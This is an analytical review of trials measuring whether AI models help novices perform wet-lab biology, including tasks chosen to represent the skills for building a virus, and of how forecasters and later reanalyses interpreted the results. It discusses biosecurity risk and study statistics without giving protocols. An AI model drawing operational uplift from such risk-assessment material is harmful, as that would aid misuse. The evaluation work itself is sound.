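A person can write a good plan for an experiment without being able to carry it out, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. This is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Two teams therefore gave AI models to novices doing harmless tasks in a wet lab. The first trial had 10 participants and the second had 153.

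### The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recruited ten employees with no wet-lab experience and put five in each arm. The task was a common procedure with bacteria that takes about three days, and everyone could try it twice. On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm completed all three days, compared with one in the control arm. After two attempts, four people in the AI arm and three in the control arm had finished, but a chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for only three in the AI arm and two in the control arm. These numbers are too small to show anything about the size of the effect. If AI made no difference, randomly splitting the ten participants would still put at least four of the seven finishers in the AI arm half the time.

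In the pilot, the researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that worked with voice and video, because they expected untrained people to prefer it to text. Volunteers found it distracting. It interrupted them with questions, some disliked its voice, and they had trouble pointing the camera at their work. It also kept telling them to press a red button that did not exist. Most volunteers went back to reading text. In the final version, participants typed prompts to ChatGPT o1 in a terminal, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode. That seemed to solve the red-button problem, but the answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Adding voice and video does not necessarily make up for low tool proficiency, at least when the interface is as immature as the one first tried here.

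Experts also helped participants who got stuck. In the AI arm, they could help write another prompt but not help with the next step of the procedure. The experts' help let more people reach the later stages, but it means that the AI arm's results partly reflect the experts' skill with prompts as well as the participants' own. Because both arms received help, it is also hard to say how many people would have finished alone.

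The researchers argued that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, the outcomes are too hard to measure, and regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They prefer to record in detail where people make mistakes and how they use the model, and they treat these observations as a main result alongside the completion figures. As a rule of thumb, they set the size of the AI arm at about the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. A dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up would therefore call for 100 people, which they hope is enough to catch uplift that occurs 1% of the time. However, a group of that size would miss such uplift more than a third of the time, and a single success would not show that the AI had caused it.

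Their preference for description makes sense for a study of ten people, and a table of completion rates would not have shown the red-button problem. It is less convincing as a general rule. Differences between people are a reason to recruit more participants, and a company deciding whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help needs some estimate of how much it helps.

### The design of Active Site's trial

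*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that combined detailed records of behaviour with a formal test. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, and randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm. Most were undergraduates, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

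Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three, the core tasks, were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out methods and choose materials themselves. They could make as many attempts as they liked, and the assessors did not know which arm a sample came from.

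The AI arm could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The control arm could use the internet, but AI tools and AI search summaries were blocked. Four people in the control arm later admitted to some AI use, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions.

Active Site ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, so each participant had at most 156 hours. It prohibited participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions. This rule kept the hours equal and made it harder for AI help to reach the control arm, but it also meant that learning to use the models took time away from laboratory work. An attacker could spend the evenings reading, planning and practising with a chatbot. Participants also had less time for some tasks than the total suggests. Active Site released the RNA task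 only in session 23, which left 17 sessions for it, and participants were often busy with other tasks during those sessions.

### What the shared training controls for

Every participant took a four-hour, vendor-neutral course on language models before Active Site assigned anyone to an arm. The course included written advice on prompting and self-paced exercises on dealing with facts that models invent and on using features such as image and document reading. The exercises used scenarios close to biology but no examples from the study's tasks.

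Because both arms took the course, the trial avoids the problem of the bundled treatment. The difference between the arms is the effect of AI access among people with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues obscure this in one passage by describing the AI arm as having "LLMs with LLM training", as if only that arm had been trained.

Even with the course, the result still depends on how skilled participants were with AI. The course may have raised that skill, but the trial cannot show whether it did, because every group was trained and the researchers judged AI skill only from self-reports and usage records. In the earlier notation, the trial estimates U(s, H) at H = 156 hours, averaged over the participants' skill levels after four hours of exercises. People with forty hours of coaching, or a year of daily use at work, might gain more.

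Four hours is also only about a fortieth of the time participants could spend in the laboratory. The AI arm had eight weeks to improve through practice, but nobody coached them on their use of the models. For logistical reasons, Active Site randomised within the morning and afternoon groups, not within levels of AI skill. The two arms still rated language models similarly for usefulness and ease of use, with averages of 3.8 in the AI arm and 3.9 in the control arm on a five-point scale.

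### Completion and partial progress

The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed them (p = 0.759). The test was one-sided, so it could detect only a benefit from AI. The results for all tasks, rounded to whole percentages, were as follows.

| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
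| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Cell culture provides the best evidence that the AI helped. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, and they may have done so for reasons connected with the AI. Both p-values are one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double them.

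The AI arm succeeded at cell culture in an average of 33.3 days, about six days sooner than the control arm's 39.3. These averages count people who never succeeded as having used the whole 53-day window. The trial's estimates are that half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31 and half of the control arm by day 45, only about a week before the end. The control arm was still catching up then, and nobody knows whether the gap would have closed in a longer trial.

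Participants chose which tasks to work on, but they had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Some of the AI arm's lead in virus production may therefore have come from more of its participants being able to attempt it.

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual ability. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A 10% success rate would therefore become about 14%, with an interval from 7% to 26%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that the planned ones lacked power, so it is weaker evidence than a preplanned test. Still, it makes a very large average effect unlikely for these users under these conditions.

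A minority of participants could still have benefited much more than the average. If everyone had the same chance of success without AI and four fifths of participants gained nothing from using it, a ratio of 1.4 would mean that AI tripled the success rate of the remaining fifth. The trial provides no evidence of such a group, but the pooled estimate does not rule one out.

The records of partial progress also favour the AI. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI arm got that far. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning, which was the one that counted as success, so a lead in partial progress does not always mean a higher success rate. In a model of how far each participant got, the probability that AI access helped ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. The 22 comparisons are far from independent, since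 the same people appear in all of them and nobody can reach a late step without passing the early ones.

### Low completion and the forecasts

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to finish the core tasks, a difference they would have had a 90% chance of detecting with about 75 people per arm. The simulated success rates for the control arm were close for cell culture (53% expected, 55% observed) but far too high for cloning (58.5% expected, 18% observed) and virus production (42% expected, 12% observed).

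Only nine participants in the whole trial finished, so the main comparison had little statistical power. A trial like this would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing (raising a rate of 6.6% to about 12%), and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them (to about 17%). Active Site acknowledges in its summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. It attributes the low completion rates to the difficulty of the tasks, the short timeframe and participants' inexperience.

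Completion also seems to have depended heavily on personal ability, which makes a small difference between the arms even harder to interpret. Five members of the control arm succeeded at both cloning and virus production, compared with the one or two expected if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other.

Most forecasters had expected both the novices and the AI to do better. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. However, the groups were small and the differences between them were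 not statistically significant. Forecasters were too optimistic even about the control arm, so part of their error was unrelated to AI. The rest could have come from overrating the models, the novices' ability to use them, or how much anyone could learn in eight weeks.

The results changed opinion only slightly. After learning them, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents predicted that, in a repeat of the trial with newer models, 7% of the AI arm would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The question specified the same design, so these forecasts are for novices who have had a short course, not for practised users. In the same surveys, respondents gave a median estimate of 0.7% for the outbreak risk if a future trial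 were to find that 25% of people finished with AI and 5% without.

### Usage, experience and success

Over the eight weeks, model use among participants in the AI arm ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They averaged 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills people learn by watching. However, the AI arm spread its use over several models, so these ratings do not show that YouTube helped more than the models combined.

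Forty per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, even though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. This resembles the worry that novices do not know what their tools can do, although the training had covered image tools. The true share may be lower because the count leaves out Claude, which produced about a quarter of the tokens but whose records did not include uploaded files.

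Hong and colleagues tested whether usage or experience was related to success. They did this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The table gives the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure. An odds ratio of 1 means no relationship.

| Measure | What the ratio describes | Estimate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per session | Odds of success within the AI arm | 1.39 (0.71 to 2.73) |
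| Images uploaded | Odds of success within the AI arm | 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52) |
| Self-reported earlier AI experience | Change in the AI's effect on the odds of success | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) |

None of these is statistically significant. Non-verbal reasoning was the only trait that clearly predicted success. The odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in it, and the effect was about equal in both arms.

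The researchers concluded that using the models more did not improve results, and that this argues against a simple dose-response relationship. The interval for tokens is too wide to support much of a conclusion either way. With the AI arm's average success rate of 69% as the baseline, the interval allows a heavy user's chance of success to be anywhere from 61% to 86%, and the upper end would be an important effect.

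A bigger difficulty is that participants chose how much to use the models, and people often ask for help because something has gone wrong. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem confounding by indication, in which patients who take the most medicine may do worse because they were sicker to begin with. In an invented example, participants whose cells die early send 60 prompts a day, and AI raises their success rate from 20% to 60%. The other participants send 10 prompts a day, and AI raises their rate from 70% to 80%. An analyst who looks only at the AI arm sees heavy users succeeding less often than light users, although AI raised the heavy users' success rate by 40 percentage points and the light users' by only 10. The same problem applies to images, since a novice is more likely to photograph cells that look unhealthy.

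The amount of use also doesn't measure skill. A proficient user may get a correct answer from one well-written prompt, while someone else gets nothing useful from a long conversation. Either can succeed or fail for other reasons, so token counts could be unrelated to success even if proficiency mattered a great deal.

The result on earlier AI experience is harder to dismiss, because participants had that experience before they joined an arm. More experienced participants did slightly better than others in the control arm and slightly worse in the AI arm, the opposite of what we would expect if proficiency increased uplift. The upper end of the interval is only a 16% increase in the AI's effect for each standard deviation of experience. This is some evidence that ordinary experience with chatbots does not make a large difference to uplift in cell culture.

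It is much weaker evidence about proficiency in general. As in OpenAI's study, frequent use of a chatbot does not imply skill at using it for research. The course may also have narrowed the gap between beginners and regular users. Participants completed the baseline surveys at the fifth session, so a good or bad first week with the models could have influenced their answers.

Skill with AI is unlikely to show much effect in cell culture because, according to Hong and colleagues, participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for it from the models. Cloning required the models to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got these wrong. Participants in the AI arm first requested materials sooner than those in the control arm, but they requested the correct ones at a similar rate. Knowing how to give a model the right context and check its answers would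 plausibly have mattered more for cloning. However, only 12 people in the AI arm succeeded at cloning, too few to compare skilled users with unskilled ones.

### Why strong models helped so little

The trial's results contrast sharply with how the models score when tested alone. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to participants, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap.

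The first is that benchmarks overstate how useful a model is to a novice. Experts write the questions in the correct technical terms, whereas novices may not know what to ask, whether an answer is wrong, or what to ask next. Text may also be a poor way to teach skills that people normally learn by demonstration. The researchers point out that between weeks 2 and 8, participants using AI lost confidence in it, while the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so the loss of confidence was probably not just a reaction to hard tasks.

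The second explanation is that the trial understates what more proficient novices could do. Using a model well may take more prompting skill than participants had after four hours of training and any later practice. The researchers suggest that future trials offer stronger and more frequent training. They think both explanations could be true. They also caution against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could achieve with additional tools built around the models.

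A longer course on prompting could help novices a lot if they mainly lack skill with the tool, but it will not help much if they mainly lack the biology to judge an answer. An attacker could acquire skill with the tool without any scientific training. The trial's data do not show which explanation is right. Heavy users may have done no better than light users because they prompted badly, or because the models had little to offer on the task however well people prompted. A fall in confidence also fits both explanations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the chat logs, suggests that the models' own errors and their poor handling of low-quality prompts both played a part.

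Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, develops the second explanation in an essay for METR published the day after the paper. Righetti argues that trials like this one measure both the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it, so a low score could come from either. If many participants are slow to learn how to use AI well, the trial will underestimate what the same model could do for people with more time to learn. Righetti gives the missing image uploads as an example but says more data is needed to know whether images help.

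Righetti also notes that other developers can take months to build tools and techniques on top of a new model. Participants in a trial can use only what exists while it runs, so even highly trained participants would lack these later tools and techniques. Hong and colleagues give the example of Biomni Lab, a later system specialised in biology that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory protocols. Four new frontier models also came out during the trial, and participants received GPT-5 only in the later weeks.

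None of this proves that the trial underestimated the real effect, and Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials tend to overestimate or underestimate it. Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, supplied the materials and simplified some of the tasks. Real attackers would have to handle all of that themselves, and AI might help more or less with that than it did with the participants' lab work. Righetti also believes the results show that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. That conclusion is reasonable for novices with a short course and 156 hours, but it is less well supported for people who already know how to get good work out of a model.

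## What the Active Site chat logs show about user error and model error

When Active Site's results came out, some readers thought they confirmed that laboratory work depends on know-how a chatbot cannot pass on. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from RAND and the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out where people in the AI arm had gone wrong. The team had some ties to the original trial, as Hong and colleagues thank one of its members for help with the trial's design and operations and another for comments on the paper.

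### Recoding one step of the cloning task

The team looked first at molecular cloning, the one task in which the AI arm succeeded less often than the control arm. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and decide how to join them. Anyone who understands the sequences can work this out on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues chose to study this step because later success depended on it, they expected a model with enough context to get it right, and the notebooks made the outcome fairly easy to check.

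In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to make both required products, so most of the failures seemed to happen at the bench.

However, many of the 56 had requested other pieces along with the correct ones. The notebooks show that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt. The original coding had already counted four of them as wrong. The other 23 had requested the right pieces but used a different combination. Another four people used the right pieces with the wrong method, which leaves 29 of the 56 whose design could have worked.

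| Stage in the AI arm | Original coding | Recoding from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 of 77 (78%) | 60 of 77 (78%) |
| Had the right pieces | 56 of 60 (93%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Had the right pieces and the right method | Not coded | 29 of 60 (48%) |
| Succeeded, among those who had passed the design stage | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The recoding does not change the overall success rate, which is the product of the rates at each stage:

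original coding: 60/77 × 56/60 × 12/56 = 12/77

recoding: 60/77 × 29/60 × 12/29 = 12/77

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 ended with a design that could not work, and 17 had a workable design but still did not succeed.

Even those last 17 may have failed for reasons other than poor hands-on technique. To succeed, they needed two products with no sequence errors, and they had to analyse the sequencing results themselves before submitting. Some may also have run out of time. In the AI arm, 22 people made at least one product that met a looser standard, compared with 18 in the control arm, so many people had enough bench skill to get at least partway.

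### Why 41% may be too high

Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%", but they acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people with wrong designs would have failed that stage anyway.

The 29 people with workable designs had solved a puzzle that the other 31 had not, so they may have been more careful, better at reasoning or more persistent, all of which would also help at the bench. If so, the other 31 would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with a correct design. A similar problem affects *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well models plan cloning work. Its simulator reports only the first error that blocks a plan, so the result does not show whether the later steps would have worked.

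Using each person's last attempt can also skew the bench success rate. Someone may start with the right design, fail at the bench, conclude that the design was wrong and switch to a worse one. The recoding counts this person as a design failure and leaves them out of the 29, which makes the rate look too high. If five of the 31 had done this, the rate would be 12 of 34, or 35%. The rate can also look too low, because the 29 include anyone who found the right design only in the final week and had little time to carry it out.

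The 41% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 29 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%, and this range does not account for selection bias.

The estimate of how much uplift better advice could have produced depends heavily on which success rate is used. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had ended up with a workable design. If the 31 whose designs were actually wrong had then succeeded 41% of the time, the AI arm would have had about 25 successes (32%) instead of 12. The control arm had 14 successes among 76 people (18%), so the difference would have been significant on the trial's one-sided test. At a 20% success rate, the AI arm would have had about 18 successes (23%), and the difference would not have been significant.

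These counts describe only the AI arm, so they do not measure uplift by themselves. In the original coding, both arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. The control arm may also have used wrong combinations just as often, in which case the models' advice on this step was about as useful as an internet search. If the control arm made fewer such mistakes, the models' advice made participants do worse on this step.

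### Whether the mistake was the user's or the model's

A notebook records which pieces a person used, but not necessarily why. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that these mistakes may partly explain the trial's low uplift. Model error explains the unworkable designs of 31 people better than bench skill does, but user error may also have contributed.

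A model can give wrong advice even when it has all the information it needs. It can also give wrong advice because the user left out the sequences or described the goal vaguely, and the model responded with a guess instead of a clarifying question. A proficient user or a better model would have avoided the second kind of mistake. Participants may also have misread or distrusted a correct answer.

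The 23 people who requested the right pieces but used others could fit any of these accounts. Some may have ordered extra pieces because they were unsure of the model's answer, which is sensible if they could choose between them later. They had some feedback, since anyone who had made a product could send it for sequencing and get results within a day. A proficient user might have shown the model a disappointing result and asked what had gone wrong. Others may never have made anything they could test.

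Researchers can separate user error from model error by changing one side of the conversation at a time. If the same model answers correctly when given an expert's prompt, the participant's prompt was the problem. Researchers can also give the participant's original prompt to a newer model. If that model answers correctly, user skill was a limit only because the older model depended on skilled prompting.

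### Older and newer models on low-quality prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues compared advice from mid-2025 and 2026 models and found that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones do not. The older models also did much worse with low-quality prompts. In the team's illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces and method, and a 2026 model recommends the right ones. They do not quantify the improvement in their summary, but they infer that future trials with better models could find greater uplift.

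The improvement fits other evidence about newer models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult benchmark tasks they consider relevant to real-world risk. However, these scores come from models working alone, not from people using them.

The finding about low-quality prompts matters more for tool proficiency. An invented example shows why. Suppose an older model gives correct design advice on 80% of good prompts and 30% of poor ones, while a newer model does so on 95% and 85%. Suppose also that users follow the advice and that 40% of those with a correct design succeed at the bench.

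| | Success with good prompts | Success with poor prompts | Difference due to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 32% | 12% | 20 points |
| Newer model | 38% | 34% | 4 points |

With the newer model, unskilled users gain the most and prompting skill hardly matters. A prompting course would therefore add little to a trial of the newer model, though it would have been valuable in a trial of the older one. If real models have changed in this way, the worry that Active Site's participants had too little training matters less for this step today than it did in 2025. A trial with the newer model would also be more informative about skilled attackers, because skilled and unskilled users would get similar results.

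However, a small difference on one step can become a large one over a long project. Suppose a project has ten such decisions, a single uncorrected mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake is the same each time. A user who gets correct advice 95% of the time would have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting through all ten. At 85%, the chance would be about 20%. The newer model would still be far more useful to the skilled user than to the unskilled one, unless the unskilled user could correct mistakes along the way.

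Using a model well includes catching mistakes, and users need this skill even if the model can handle vague questions. They can ask a second model, check an answer with specialised software, or notice that two pieces of advice contradict each other. These habits matter most when the model is usually right, because people are then tempted to stop checking. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI often scored below the models working alone, which its researchers took as a sign that people were not using the models well.

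*BenchBench-Cloning* gives a model a single request. Its limitations section notes that scientists usually go back and forth with a model, which lets the model ask what materials are available or revise a plan after a failed experiment. A model that asks good questions makes up for some of the user's lack of skill, but the user still has to describe what happened at the bench, and a novice may not know which details matter. A prompt recorded in 2025 only partly tests a newer model, because a better first answer would have led to a different conversation.

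Interpreting failed experiments and designing experiments are separate abilities. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on the same day as the reanalysis, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI notes that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes where models still fall short. Users also have to think of showing the model an image, which many of Active Site's participants apparently never did.

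### The dispute over hands-on know-how

If the main barrier is manual skill, better advice and better prompting will both have limited effects. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the paper on the Los Alamos pilot, presents a similar view, that skill rather than knowledge is often the primary barrier for an untrained person.

Nine days before the reanalysis, SecureBio published a reply to this kind of argument, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four others, 2026). It argues that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Jia and colleagues estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to local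 conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a "legitimate" barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills.

They also distinguish physical skill, such as muscle memory, from know-how that people could write down but usually don't. A model could plausibly supply much of this unwritten know-how. A person can also use a model to learn how to practise a physical technique, but still has to practise it.

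Active Site's results support the claim that people can learn basic techniques quickly. In the warm-up task of measuring liquids, half of the AI arm had succeeded after about two days and half of the control arm after about three (one-sided p = 0.016). Those who succeeded took a median of five attempts with AI and eight without it. Average times did not clearly differ between the arms, so the evidence that AI sped up this skill is mixed. More than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture without a teacher. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the assumption that cell culture is difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

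Jia and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. Most of these people had instructors, and Jia and colleagues themselves estimate that supervision cuts the time needed for manual techniques from weeks to days. Their time estimates come from the team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not from an experiment. Few of Active Site's participants completed all three core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory. Basic techniques may be easy to learn individually but hard to combine without error.

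The reanalysis weakens the case that bench skill explains the poor cloning results, since about half of those who requested materials ended with a design that could not have worked however well they carried it out. Bench skill may still matter, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable design failed, and the others might have done worse even with one. A future trial could measure the two barriers separately by giving a third group correct written instructions instead of a model. If that group also failed, better advice alone would not be enough for people with that much practice. If it did much better than the AI arm, the larger problem would be the models' advice or the participants' ability to get good advice from them.

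## Scale AI and SecureBio's study of novices with several models and longer hours

Active Site's participants often went wrong on a design step that they could have solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices only on computer-based work of that kind. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. They estimated that AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. However, on several tests the novices with AI scored well below the models working alone, as patients and doctors have in some medical trials. The novices were probably using only part of what the models could do.

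### Participants, tasks and time limits

The study had 57 participants in two cohorts. One cohort of ten people, mostly from subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between AI access and the internet alone from task to task, so each person served as their own comparison. This removes differences in talent between the two conditions, but one task can affect performance on the next. Someone who learns some virology from a chatbot may search better on the next question, which would shrink the measured effect. Participants may also try less hard just after losing access to the chatbot, which would enlarge it.

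The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did a single long task, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one arm. The cohorts did different tasks, so the study can't show whether programmers gained more from AI than humanities graduates.

All 57 participants were classed as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds, although one mentioned "past wet lab work" in their notes. Many already had experience with AI. Some people in both cohorts had evaluated language models or written prompts, and the paper says participants ranged from science students to "expert red teamers", whose job is to test models by attacking them. The paper describes no onboarding, so participants relied on the skill they arrived with and what they picked up during the study. The ten people in the first cohort could practise on dozens of questions, while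 most of the programmers had one task.

| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Hour cap for each |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 1.5 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 1.5 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 28 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 18 | 4 |
| ABC-Bench (coding for biology) | 3 | 5 |
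| World Class Biology (research questions) | 20 | 6 |
| Long-Form Virology (a design project in six parts) | 1 | 13 |

Four fifths of the tasks had a 90-minute limit. The 13-hour limit mentioned in the abstract applied to only one project, which 15 people attempted. Participants could stop early if they felt they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check.

### The pooled result and the odds ratio

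The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy corresponds to odds of 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219, or about 18%. That matches the reported 17% apart from rounding.

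The ratio of the accuracies is therefore about 3.4, and the difference is about 12 percentage points. If accuracy without AI is 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy between roughly 12% and 27% with AI. The distinction between an odds ratio and a ratio of accuracies matters more when people do well without help. The same odds ratio would raise a score from 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies, and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, does the same with a rounded figure. Both follow the paper's own abstract.

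The 17% is also lower than most of the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for individual tests, which run from 25% to 78% in the AI arm. They say they adjusted for variability. An adjusted estimate like this usually describes a typical person on a typical question, and it falls below the plain average when a few easy questions pull the average up. For example, if half the questions gave a 2% chance of success and half gave 50%, the average would be 26%, but the midpoint on the log-odds scale would be about 12%. The individual test scores are a better guide to how often participants were right.

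### Where AI helped and where it did not

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting experiments, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it. The largest difference was on an ABC-Bench task in designing DNA fragments, where they averaged 77.8% with AI and 16.7% without it. Fifteen people did that task, so one or two different results could have changed the gap a lot. If the scoring was pass or fail, the averages would fit seven successes out of nine with AI and one out of six without it.

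Novices with AI also beat biology experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts averaged 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. They scored higher than the novices on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison favours the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30. The AI arm's scores on the pathogen test rose with time, so its lead over the experts would have been smaller with equal time.

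The AI arm did no better than the control arm on Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour project, averaging 53.4% to the control arm's 58.2%. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the project relied on and two hours to read it. They suggest that participants therefore had to understand the information rather than find it, which left less for the models to help with. That seems plausible. If it is right, a study that supplies the key document will understate the uplift for an attacker who would have had to find it, but not for one who already has it.

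### The gap between assisted novices and models alone

The study has the three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, since it also tested the models without human users.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
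| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model), 10.7% (average model) |

A participant who pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer could have expected to score about 49% on the molecular biology test. The novices scored about half that. They seem to have missed correct answers that the model could have given them, and more skill with the tools might have helped them get some of these. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that users "were not eliciting the strongest available contributions" from the models.

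Two sets of results from models alone support this. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models ten times each and found that OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as experts on the text-only part of the virology test. Participants in the novice study could use o3 but scored only a quarter higher than the experts, though the questions may have differed. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested agents, which are models with a scaffold that lets them write code and work through steps without a user. Every agent beat the median expert on all three coding tasks, including one on which both arms of the novice study scored zero. The scaffold handled work that participants using a chat window had to manage themselves, so this gap reflects tools as well as skill.

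The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, partly because the comparison uses the best model. That model is known only after the answers are marked, and picking it afterwards favours a model that scored well by chance. Participants chose among several models without knowing which would do best. A sensible user who picked one at random would, on average, get the average model's score, and the novices matched that score almost exactly on the pathogen test. Some of the shortfall on the other tests may therefore come from choosing weaker models rather than prompting them badly.

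The prompts differed too. The researchers gave each model the whole question in a standard form, while a participant might ask about one term, or request a general procedure and compare it with the answer choices, as one participant described doing. Asking in this way can teach the user something, but it can also leave out details that the model needs.

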